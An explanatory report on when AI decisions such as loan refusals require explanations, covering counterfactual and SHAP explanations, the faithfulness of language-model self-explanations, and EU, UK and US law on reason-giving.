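# Which AI decisions warrant an explanation and which do not

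## What an explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why the system reached that particular decision. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software trained on past cases to score, rank or sort people, and those who lose out often want to know why. Computer scientists study how to produce such explanations in a field called explainable AI, or XAI. Lawyers and philosophers argue over who is entitled to an explanation and what it should contain. Most of the argument concerns adverse decisions, which deny people something or leave them worse off, but *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) also calls for explanations of favourable automated decisions.

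### A refused loan

Suppose a woman called Ruth applies to a bank for a loan. She earns £30,000 a year and owes £12,000. The bank runs her details through a scoring model, a program that estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, and it refuses anyone whose estimate is above 10%. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose also that the model uses only income and debts, and that its estimates run like this:

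| | Debts of £2,000 | Debts of £12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £60,000 | 4% | 6% |
| Income of £30,000 | 9% | 16% |

The model puts Ruth's chance of default at 16%, above the bank's limit of 10%, so the bank turns her down. The explanation is that her income and debts together put her over the limit. This doesn't show that the bank was right to refuse. To show that, the bank needs a justification, which gives grounds for thinking that a decision, or the use of a system, is right or acceptable, whatever caused the output. The bank could say that people with estimates above 10% default too often for the loans to be profitable, or that it has tested the model on thousands of earlier borrowers.

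Writers disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes them: an explanation describes how a decision arose, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, more or less merges them, since it describes the main aim of explaining as "justifying a particular result". Distinguishing them is more useful, because a bank can have one without the other. It could have excellent evidence that its model predicts well but no idea why the model put Ruth at 16%. It could also know exactly why, say because the model relied on her neighbourhood, but be unable to justify the result.

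Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, uses the example of a judge to distinguish justifying a decision from explaining what produced it. Intuition or bias may move a judge towards a verdict, but the published reasons cite facts and statutes, and nobody expects them to include a record of the judge's neurons firing. Górski concludes that a refused borrower needs a justification in legal and practical terms more than a technical account of the model. This is a fair criticism of technical accounts, since few borrowers can use them. But a justification can also be a post hoc rationalisation, a reason constructed to defend a decision after it was made, which did not produce it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that an American creditor could give an innocuous reason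 for refusing a loan when the real basis was a protected characteristic such as race. Where this is a concern, even a good justification cannot replace a true explanation.

Ruth may care less about either than about getting the loan. Recourse is what a person can change to get a different decision next time. According to the table, paying off £10,000 of debt would lower her estimate to 9%, and she could reapply. A true explanation may contain no recourse, or only part of what she needs. If the model had marked her down for being 55, she could do nothing about it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives a test case based on US public housing rules, in which a family has assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars the family. A language model (a program that generates text, like those behind chatbots) correctly gave the assets as a reason for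 the refusal but left out the home. A family that responded by bringing its assets under the limit would be refused again.

To contest a decision is to challenge it as wrong and ask for it to be reversed. Suppose £10,000 of Ruth's recorded debt is a card balance that she cleared last year. The explanation is still accurate, because the model did score her on debts of £12,000. But the refusal is wrong, and advice to pay off £10,000 is useless to her because she does not owe it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a mortgage applicant in this position and observe that the bank would do better to check its record with her. They add that a person who asks for recourse accepts the decision as sound and wants to know how to meet its requirements, while a person who contests it suspects that something went wrong and may face an institution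 that would rather not find out. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes the related point that an applicant who is told her debt-to-income ratio is too high may understand the decision perfectly and still be unable to check the figure.

### One decision or the whole system

The bank could also tell Ruth how its model works in general, including which data it uses, how much weight income usually carries and how often the model errs. That would not explain why the bank refused her, because the factor that matters most across all applicants can differ from the one that decides a single case. In Górski's illustration, income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides one particular case. Computer scientists call an account of one decision a local explanation and an account of the model's general behaviour a global one. The ICO similarly distinguishes outcome-based explanations,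 about a particular result, from process-based ones, about how an organisation designed and governs its system. It lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale explanation and part of the data explanation would tell Ruth why the bank refused her, and so count as explanations in the narrow sense used here. Most of the rest describes the system or justifies its use.

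Which kind of explanation is useful depends largely on who is asking. A list of numerical weights, for example, could help the model's developer but be useless to Ruth, the person affected. Ruth wants to know what counted against her and whether the bank has her details right. The loan officer who uses the output wants to know whether to follow it this time, perhaps because Ruth has just mentioned a new job that is not on the form. A reviewer, such as an auditor, a regulator or a court, wants evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones, and may need to compare many refusals. The developer is looking for faults, and an explanation of one bad refusal may reveal that the model has learned to rely on some accident of the training data.

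### Three forms of explanation

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues, who brought the idea into this debate, used the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. They define the explanation as a statement of how the result would differ if some inputs had other values and everything else stayed the same, ideally with the smallest possible change. Finding one doesn't require looking inside the model, only running altered applications through it and seeing which pass. Suppose Ruth, too, would have passed with an income of £45,000, or with her current income and debts of £2,000. Both explanations are true, and somebody has to choose which one to give her.

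A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output. LIME, a well-known method, builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to Ruth's, and takes the scores from the simple model. SHAP calculates the scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. Shanklin and colleagues describe a version that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for loan refusals. It starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and averages the effect of each switch over every possible order.

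With two inputs this is easy to do by hand. If the reference applicant has an income of £60,000, debts of £2,000 and an estimate of 4%, Ruth's estimate is 12 points higher. If income switches first, the estimate rises from 4% to 9%, and the debts then take it from 9% to 16%, so income adds 5 points and debts add 7. If the debts switch first, they add 2 points and income adds 10. The averages are 7.5 points for income and 4.5 for debts. These figures depend on the choice of reference applicant. Income's larger score also doesn't mean that Ruth should try to change her income first, since her debts may well be easier to change.

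The third form, a self-explanation, is a language model's own statement of why it gave an output. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the details of real loans from the US platform LendingClub and asked each for the probability of full repayment and a brief explanation. For Ruth, such an explanation might read, "Her debts are high relative to her income, which raises the risk of default."

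### Faithful and plausible

That sentence about Ruth sounds right, but whether it is right depends on what the model did with her application. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the bank moves to a larger model that also uses postcodes, and Ruth's postcode puts her over the limit. A letter that gives low income as the reason would be plausible to Ruth, who knows that £30,000 is not a large income, but it would be unfaithful. Giving her postcode as the reason would be faithful, but she might mistake it for a clerical error.

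AlMarri and colleagues found both patterns in their loan data. When asked, all three language models gave a high debt-to-income ratio as a reason to doubt repayment, as any banker would. But for one of them, Google's Gemma-2-9B, SHAP values suggested that high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. The researchers also trained LightGBM, a conventional scoring model that adds together the results of many small decision trees. In that model, higher interest rates went with higher predicted repayment. A faithful explanation of the model would have to include this, though most borrowers would find it absurd. The language models were small and SHAP values are themselves estimates, so these particular findings may not generalize. They still show why a reason that seems sensible to a reader may not be the one that drove the decision, and why its seeming sensible is poor evidence that it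 was.

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful either, because an explanation can track a model's process accurately and still be too technical for anyone to act on (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*).

### Why the makers cannot just look

A bank may need special methods to find out why its own software refused someone, though it did not with older software. A traditional scorecard awards points for each answer on the form, so a clerk can retrace the decision by adding them up again. Early rule-based systems could justify a recommendation by printing the rule that produced it.

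Many newer systems are neural networks, which have layers of simple numerical units between the input and the output. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the outputs fit the past cases, so nobody writes the rule that connects income to risk. The bank's engineers can print every weight and still be unable to find the reason for Ruth's refusal, because no single weight stands for anything like "too much debt". *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) traces the difficulty partly to the size of such systems and partly to their training, which settles some of the program without human supervision, so people may not know which parts follow from their own choices and which from the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out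 that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network learned what it did. Companies also keep their models secret, but that is a separate problem that a court order could solve.

Some learned models are less opaque than this. Logistic regression, long a standard method in credit scoring, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a trained person can follow it. Many other models fall somewhere in between. Anyone can read one small decision tree, but LightGBM adds up the outputs of many trees, and nobody can read the sum of thousands. AlMarri and colleagues call LightGBM transparent, which seems generous, given that they allowed it up to 10,000 trees.

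A language model is at least as opaque as any of these, but it does not seem so. A scoring model outputs only 16%, and an analyst who wants a reason has to apply a separate method. When a language model produces the estimate, the loan officer can type "why?" and get a fluent paragraph in reply. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against treating that paragraph as a colleague's testimony, because a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. The loan prompt described above illustrates the problem. It asked for the probability first and the explanation second, and since these models generate text in sequence, the explanation could not have influenced the number.

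The explanation could still be correct. A false one is usually called a confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of one's own reasons, given without intent to deceive. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In a companion experiment on loan repayment, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects small models reported matched the measured ones for only 3 to 8 of 12 inputs. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations do help observers predict what a model will do.

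A bank that has refused Ruth credit should therefore find out first whether the law requires an explanation, as US law does when a creditor turns someone down. Next it has to decide what the explanation is for, because a reason that would help her reapply may not help her show that the bank made a mistake. It can then ask whether something else would serve that purpose better, such as letting her check her own record. If an explanation is still the right thing to offer, the bank needs to know whether Ruth could use it and whether it is true.

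## Checking whether the law requires an explanation

No single law covers every AI decision. To find out whether one applies, Ruth's bank has to ask who made the decision, how much of it was automated and how serious the effect was. The answers determine what the bank must tell her and whether it must do so without being asked. The laws differ most in how much automation they require. Some apply only where no human had real influence over the decision, some apply where software merely contributed, and the American rule on credit refusals applies even when a banker decides without software.

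### Who decided, and how far a machine did it

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person normally keeps the right to have a human intervene, to give their side of the case and to contest the decision.

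Article 22 does not mention an explanation. A passage in the GDPR's preamble does, but the preamble is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave a right to an explanation. The debate came to focus on Article 15(1)(h), which entitles anyone who asks to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22, and to information about the decision's significance and likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to reply.

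A bank can't avoid these articles by having an employee click "confirm". Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. The decision falls outside Article 22 if a loan officer weighs Ruth's new job against the score and sometimes overrules it, but not if the officer passes on every refusal unread.

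The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of sufficiently serious decisions. The order of films on a streaming site would not normally qualify.

It can be hard to tell who made a decision. Lenders often buy scores from a separate company, which can say that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, made this argument when a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret.

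In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried that if only the lender's choice counted as the decision, a borrower couldn't find out how her score was produced, because the lender doesn't know and the agency, which does, wouldn't have to tell her. The ruling addresses this problem where the score almost decides the outcome, but it leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score that it combines with its own checks.

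### What the person must then be told

The case that settled what the explanation must contain began when a mobile operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month phone contract with a customer, known in the proceedings as CK. She had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes, her credit score was good. The SCHUFA ruling implies that the agency, rather than the operator, owed her the explanation. Article 22 applied even though the sum was small.

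CK asked for the logic behind the result and did not get it. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the company had at the very least failed to explain adequately why it couldn't supply the information. When CK tried to have the decision enforced, the Vienna court handling the matter could not tell what the company had to do. It asked the CJEU in February 2022 and received an answer in February 2025.

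The European Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives a genuine right to an explanation. A person can require the organisation to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile (paragraph 66 of the judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data were used in the decision and how.

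A company therefore can't meet the requirement by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step, because neither is concise or intelligible. If Ruth's bank used a model made of thousands of decision trees, sending her the whole program would not explain its decision. A company also can't refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to describe. The Court expects it to find a simple way to convey the rationale or the criteria.

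The Court also suggested that it could be sufficiently transparent to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not make it compulsory. For Ruth it might read: "We used your income of £30,000 and your debts of £12,000. Our system put your chance of default at 16%, and we refuse anyone above 10%. With debts of £2,000 your figure would have been 9%." The first sentence matters as much as the last because it shows which data the bank used. Without it, Ruth might never notice that one of the figures was wrong.

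The word "actually" also means that Article 15 requires explanations to be faithful as well as clear. Any company planning to answer such requests with a language model's self-explanation would need evidence that the self-explanation is faithful.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law generally excluded access where it would endanger one. The Court held that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. A company that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see, so the company can still keep its secret in some cases.

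Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would confirm that a company can rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This would affect when a company may automate decisions, but it would not change Article 15(1)(h). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendments as still under negotiation after a separate AI package became law in July 2026. A month earlier, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) predicted that the Council, which represents national governments, would accept less reform than the Commission wanted.

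### When a person decides with the machine's help

The GDPR right does not cover the common case in which software makes a recommendation but an employee really does decide. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, can cover it. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision.

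The AI Act places the duty to explain on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, not the company that built it. A borrower may therefore have to ask the lender for an explanation under the AI Act and a scoring agency for one under the GDPR.

Article 86 of the Act applies only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which concerns critical infrastructure such as power supply and road traffic. The rest of the list covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms. A supplier can take a system off the high-risk list by documenting that it does only minor or preparatory work, although the authorities can overrule the supplier. EU or national law may create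 further exceptions.

Finally, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, published an argument that this makes Article 86 still secondary to the GDPR. That is right for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 adds something new for the many decisions about jobs, school places and loans that a person still makes after reading a score.

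How much Article 86 adds is less certain, since "main elements of the decision" could mean a paragraph or a sentence. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from BEUC, the European consumer organisations' federation, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling also applies to Article 86 and that the explanation must be full enough for people to spot a breach and complain. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and the Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which is similar in both. But Article 86 covers the system's role, not its logic, and an employer could reasonably say, "The software ranked you 40th of 200 and we interviewed the top 20." BEUC also wants deployers to explain without waiting for a request, but so far that is only a recommendation.

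Article 86 has a different starting date from the main rules on Annex III systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules on these systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus left on the general date of 2 August 2026, so pages such as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still give that date.

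That is formally correct, but it has little practical effect. Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in one of the postponed sections. The Commission's slides presenting its proposal to national governments, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), state that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect yet because nobody is subject to it. The final law keeps the structure the Commission described. A claimant could still argue that Annex III identifies the systems well enough without Article 6, and the Commission's view does not bind a court. Even so, a deployer can reasonably plan for 2 December 2027.

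Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already in use before that date are covered by the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A credit model that a bank introduced in 2025 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Lenders retrain their models regularly, so it will matter a good deal whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities, by contrast, must comply by 2 August 2030. Enforcement may also be uneven at first. After the Omnibus, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having fully notified their national contact points for supervising the Act, and three more countries as having done so provisionally.

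Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of a credit check, including its logic, and for a human to review it. These rights apply even if automated processing of personal data is only part of the check. Because this is a directive, the details depend on each country's legislation.

### Credit refusals in the United States

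In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a creditor that turns down an applicant to state its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The creditor must normally send this notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The same rules apply whether a model, a committee or a single banker made the decision.

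Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A creditor can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and that the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. It must give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. By the same logic, a bank whose model had marked Ruth down for her postcode would have to say so. Like the European ruling, Regulation B requires faithfulness, but it requires less detail. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the creditor can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

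The principal reasons can depend on whom the creditor compares the applicant with, and the commentary accepts more than one method. A creditor can compare her, factor by factor, with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. Against the reference applicant used earlier, who earned £60,000 and owed £2,000, Ruth's income accounted for 7.5 points of the difference and her debts for 4.5. If the bank instead compares her with someone who only just passed, with the same income as hers and debts of £2,000, all seven points of the difference come from her debts, and the letter would not mention income. Both letters would be accurate, but the second is more useful to someone who plans to reapply.

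The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has issued two circulars on complex algorithms. The first, in 2022, stated that a creditor may not use a model so opaque that the creditor can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. The second, in 2023, warned creditors against ticking the nearest item on the Bureau's sample form when the real reason is not on it. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so anyone who wants to cite either circular should first confirm its status with the Bureau. A refused borrower doesn't need the circulars to be in force, because the duty they interpreted is in the statute, the regulation and the commentary, none of which makes an exception for opaque models.

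A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a company acts against someone because of a consumer report, such as a credit file or a tenant screening report. It covers insurance, jobs and housing as well as loans. The company must name the agency that supplied the report and tell the person that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If it used a credit score, it must also give her the score and the main factors behind it. These factors explain the score but not necessarily the decision, and seeing the file could help her more than an explanation of either. The file would have shown Ruth the card balance she had already paid off.

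### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

No general federal law gives Americans a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but some states have begun to grant one. In California, regulations under the state's privacy law cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human review exempts a decision from the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. On request, the business must explain why it used the technology, how it processed the person's information to produce an output about her, and how it used that output. It can withhold trade secrets. The privacy law also exempts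 personal data governed by federal financial privacy law, so the rules don't cover many ordinary bank loans.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision in which AI was a substantial factor, including how the system contributed and what data it used. The legislature first postponed the Act to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, a person who receives an adverse decision that the technology materially influenced should get a plain-language account of the decision and the technology's part in it, along with a way to correct their data and ask for human review. Companies operating in Colorado should check the current text, since the state has already changed the law twice.

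Ruth borrows in pounds, so her case falls under UK law. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions more freely, though tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. But they must give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks and allow her to contest the result. The Act treats a decision as automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

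The new articles do not define how much information is enough or say that it must include reasons. The separate right to ask for meaningful information about the logic remains. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but do not have to follow them, because both came after the UK had left the EU's legal system. If the bank's model refused Ruth automatically, she can ask about its logic and has a good but not certain argument for an answer as specific as CK's. If a loan officer really did reconsider her case, neither right applies. The UK has no equivalent of Article 86, and its consumer credit law requires the bank only to identify any credit reference agency whose information led to the refusal.

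### What each law covers, and what none does

| Law | What triggers it | Who must explain | What the person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No meaningful human part, a significant effect and a request | The organisation that decided, or a scoring company whose score others rely on heavily | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which data went in |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Automated processing in a credit check, and a request | The lender | A clear explanation of the assessment, and human review |
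| AI Act, Article 86 (in practice from December 2027) | A significant decision based on an Annex III system's output, which the person considers harmful | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A credit refusal, automated or not | The creditor | The specific principal reasons, at once or on request |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | An adverse decision based on a consumer report | The company that used the report | The agency's name, any credit score with its main factors, and the right to dispute errors |
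| California (from January 2027) | A significant decision without real human involvement, and a request | The business | The purpose, the logic and how the business used the output |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | An adverse decision that the technology materially influenced | The deployer | A plain account of the decision and the technology's role |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement and a significant effect | The organisation that decided | Information about the decision, and its logic on request |

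Some decisions fall outside all of these laws. The largest group is decisions whose effects are too slight to qualify, such as how to rank search results, which advertisement to show or which film to recommend. Another group is decisions that private organisations make without software. An employer who rejects a candidate after reading her CV generally doesn't have to give her reasons in any of these places, unless the rejection rests on a consumer report. Public bodies and courts have separate duties to give reasons, whether or not they use AI.

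The law does not always require an explanation of more serious decisions either. A British employer can reject a candidate without explaining a software ranking to her if a manager has properly considered it. In most American states, an employer need not explain the ranking even if no human was involved, provided that it didn't come from a consumer report. In the EU, a company whose system is not on the Annex III list can avoid both the GDPR right and Article 86 by giving an employee real influence over the decision. Narrower laws cover some of the remaining decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove a user's post or suspend an account. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, gives couriers and drivers a right to an explanation of decisions that an algorithm made or supported.

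## When officials and courts must give reasons, and when they need not

Judges and officials made decisions about people's money, benefits and liberty long before software did, and lawyers had to settle which of those decisions needed reasons. The resulting rules bind councils and benefits agencies whether or not they use a model. Ruth's bank is a private company, so the rules don't bind it, but many of the arguments behind them apply to private decisions too.

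### Who has to give reasons

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act allows courts to set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary or capricious. The U.S. Supreme Court's *DACA Decision* (2020) describes this as a narrow test. Judges ask only whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided any clear error of judgement, without substituting their own view for the agency's. They can't do this unless the agency tells them what it considered. The Act also requires an agency that turns down a written request to state its grounds briefly, unless the refusal is self-explanatory or repeats an earlier one.

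English common law, by contrast, places no general duty on officials to give reasons, but judges will impose one where fairness calls for it. The leading case is *Doody*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993. Doody and several other prisoners were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary took advice from judges and then fixed the number of years each prisoner had to serve as punishment, but did not tell them what the judges had advised or why he had departed from it. The Lords held that he had to tell them the substance of the advice and give reasons if he did not follow it. Lord Mustill argued that a prisoner who was given only a number of years could not tell whether it rested on a mistake that a court could correct.

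Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly includes the duty to give reasons in a right to good administration. By its terms, it binds only EU institutions and agencies, but the EU's Court of Justice has applied a similar principle to national authorities when they implement EU law. For courts, the main European source of the duty is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) explain in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that it requires judges to give reasons for their verdicts and to disclose the relevant documents they hold. They found no case law on what Article 6 means for judges who use AI.

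Lawyers expect several benefits from the duty to give reasons. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual hope that judges who must write down their reasons for others to read will think harder and follow the law more closely. Reasons also help the losing side and higher courts find mistakes, may make a loss easier to accept, and help later decision-makers stay consistent. The evidence for these benefits is mixed. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, cite research suggesting that having to explain a decision can make it better or worse, and that seeing an explanation can reduce observers' trust.

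The first benefit also depends on who writes the explanation. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "will not write", meaning that they can't make a respectable argument for the result they had in mind, and they reconsider. But if a scoring model puts Ruth's risk at 16% and a second program then lists the main factors, the score doesn't change. Reasons can still help someone find a mistake, whether a person or a program made it.

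### Decisions that come without reasons

Even in court, most decisions come without reasons. Schauer (2009) reports in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests for review in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions after argument. It usually rejects the rest with a single sentence. Trial judges rule on objections and routine motions in a word or two, and trials would stall if judges had to explain each ruling. Appeal courts have also cut back on explanations. Between 1986 and 2008, the number of federal appeals rose by 110% and the number of judges by 15%, and the courts decided many of the easier cases from the bench or with a short opinion written only for the parties.

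Juries are a harder case because they make decisions as serious as any without explaining them. Schauer mentions the difficulty of getting twelve people to agree on reasons, and compares the jury room to a secret ballot. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that jurors who had to explain themselves in public might favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones, and that challenges to their reasoning could overburden the courts. But in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that although a jury need not give reasons, the defendant must be able to understand the verdict, for instance from precise questions that the judge put to the jury.

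American courts also generally don't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law against someone. The U.S. Supreme Court gives three reasons: the agency has to balance priorities that it understands better than a court does, its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge, and a refusal to act gives judges little to examine. The exception doesn't cover every decision that an agency describes as non-enforcement. The Court reviewed the decision to end DACA because the programme did more than protect some 700,000 people from deportation. It also had an application process and made participants eligible for work permits.

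An English case from the same year as *Doody* comes closest to the problem of opaque software. A funding council gave the Institute of Dental Surgery a lower research rating than the Institute thought it deserved, and the Institute asked for reasons. The High Court refused to order them. It thought that having to give reasons could force a panel to appear unanimous when its members disagreed, or to explain value judgements that can't be put into words.

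The High Court was deferring to academics judging work in their own field. A benefits agency making the same argument about a neural network would first have to show that its model deserved comparable trust. The other excuses are even weaker for software. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system feels no social pressure, so it doesn't need the protection that a jury gets. The shortage of judges' time matters less too, since a program that can explain one refusal can explain ten thousand at little extra cost, though building it may still be expensive.

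### What a stated reason commits its giver to

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer identified a less obvious drawback in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons", and he developed the argument in a later book. A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. If a man says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, he implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. If he says he gives to a charity because it feeds starving children, a friend who supports another charity that feeds starving children can fairly ask him for money. To refuse, he would have to explain how the two charities differ.

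Courts face the same consequence on a larger scale. When the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives in 1965, it gave the right to privacy as its reason, and lawyers later used that right in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, since people rely on both. A court that gives a broad reason therefore commits itself in future cases whose facts it can't yet know. This is sometimes a legitimate reason to say little, or to explain the result only to the parties, in a short opinion that sets no precedent.

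Suppose Ruth's bank tells her it refused her a loan because she owes £12,000. Taken as a general reason, this would count against everyone who owes £12,000, yet the bank would lend to someone who owes that much and earns £60,000. To give a reason it will stand by, the bank has to say her debts are too high for her income. Ruth can then plan around that reason, and a journalist or regulator can check whether the bank treats other people the same way.

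Schauer's argument for silence is much weaker for the bank than for a court. A court wants to keep its options open because it hasn't yet decided the next case. A bank that puts every application through one model has in effect already decided how to treat the next applicant, at least until it retrains the model, so it gives up little flexibility by telling Ruth what the model does. An official who overrides a model for one unusual person is more like the court, and has better grounds for explaining that exception narrowly.

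### Reasons made up afterwards

The best-known American rule on this subject comes from a dispute over shares. In 1937 the managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, began submitting reorganisation plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. While the SEC was considering them, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares. The SEC eventually approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but required the managers to surrender their newly bought shares at cost plus 4% interest. It reasoned that earlier court decisions barred people in positions of trust from trading in this way, though it did not accuse the managers of dishonesty.

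In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that earlier court decisions did not bar managers from trading in their company's shares during a reorganisation, as the SEC had claimed. The SEC also argued that its experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing and can exploit it. The Court accepted that the SEC might have been entitled to decide on that ground, but found that it had not done so. An agency's action had to be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

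The rule is stricter than the one for other branches of government. Stack notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and uphold lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. The *Chenery* opinion explains why agencies are treated differently from lower courts. An appeal court can supply a better legal argument because making legal arguments is part of an appeal court's job. But Congress gave this judgement about fairness to the SEC, so judges who supplied the missing reason would be making the SEC's decision for it.

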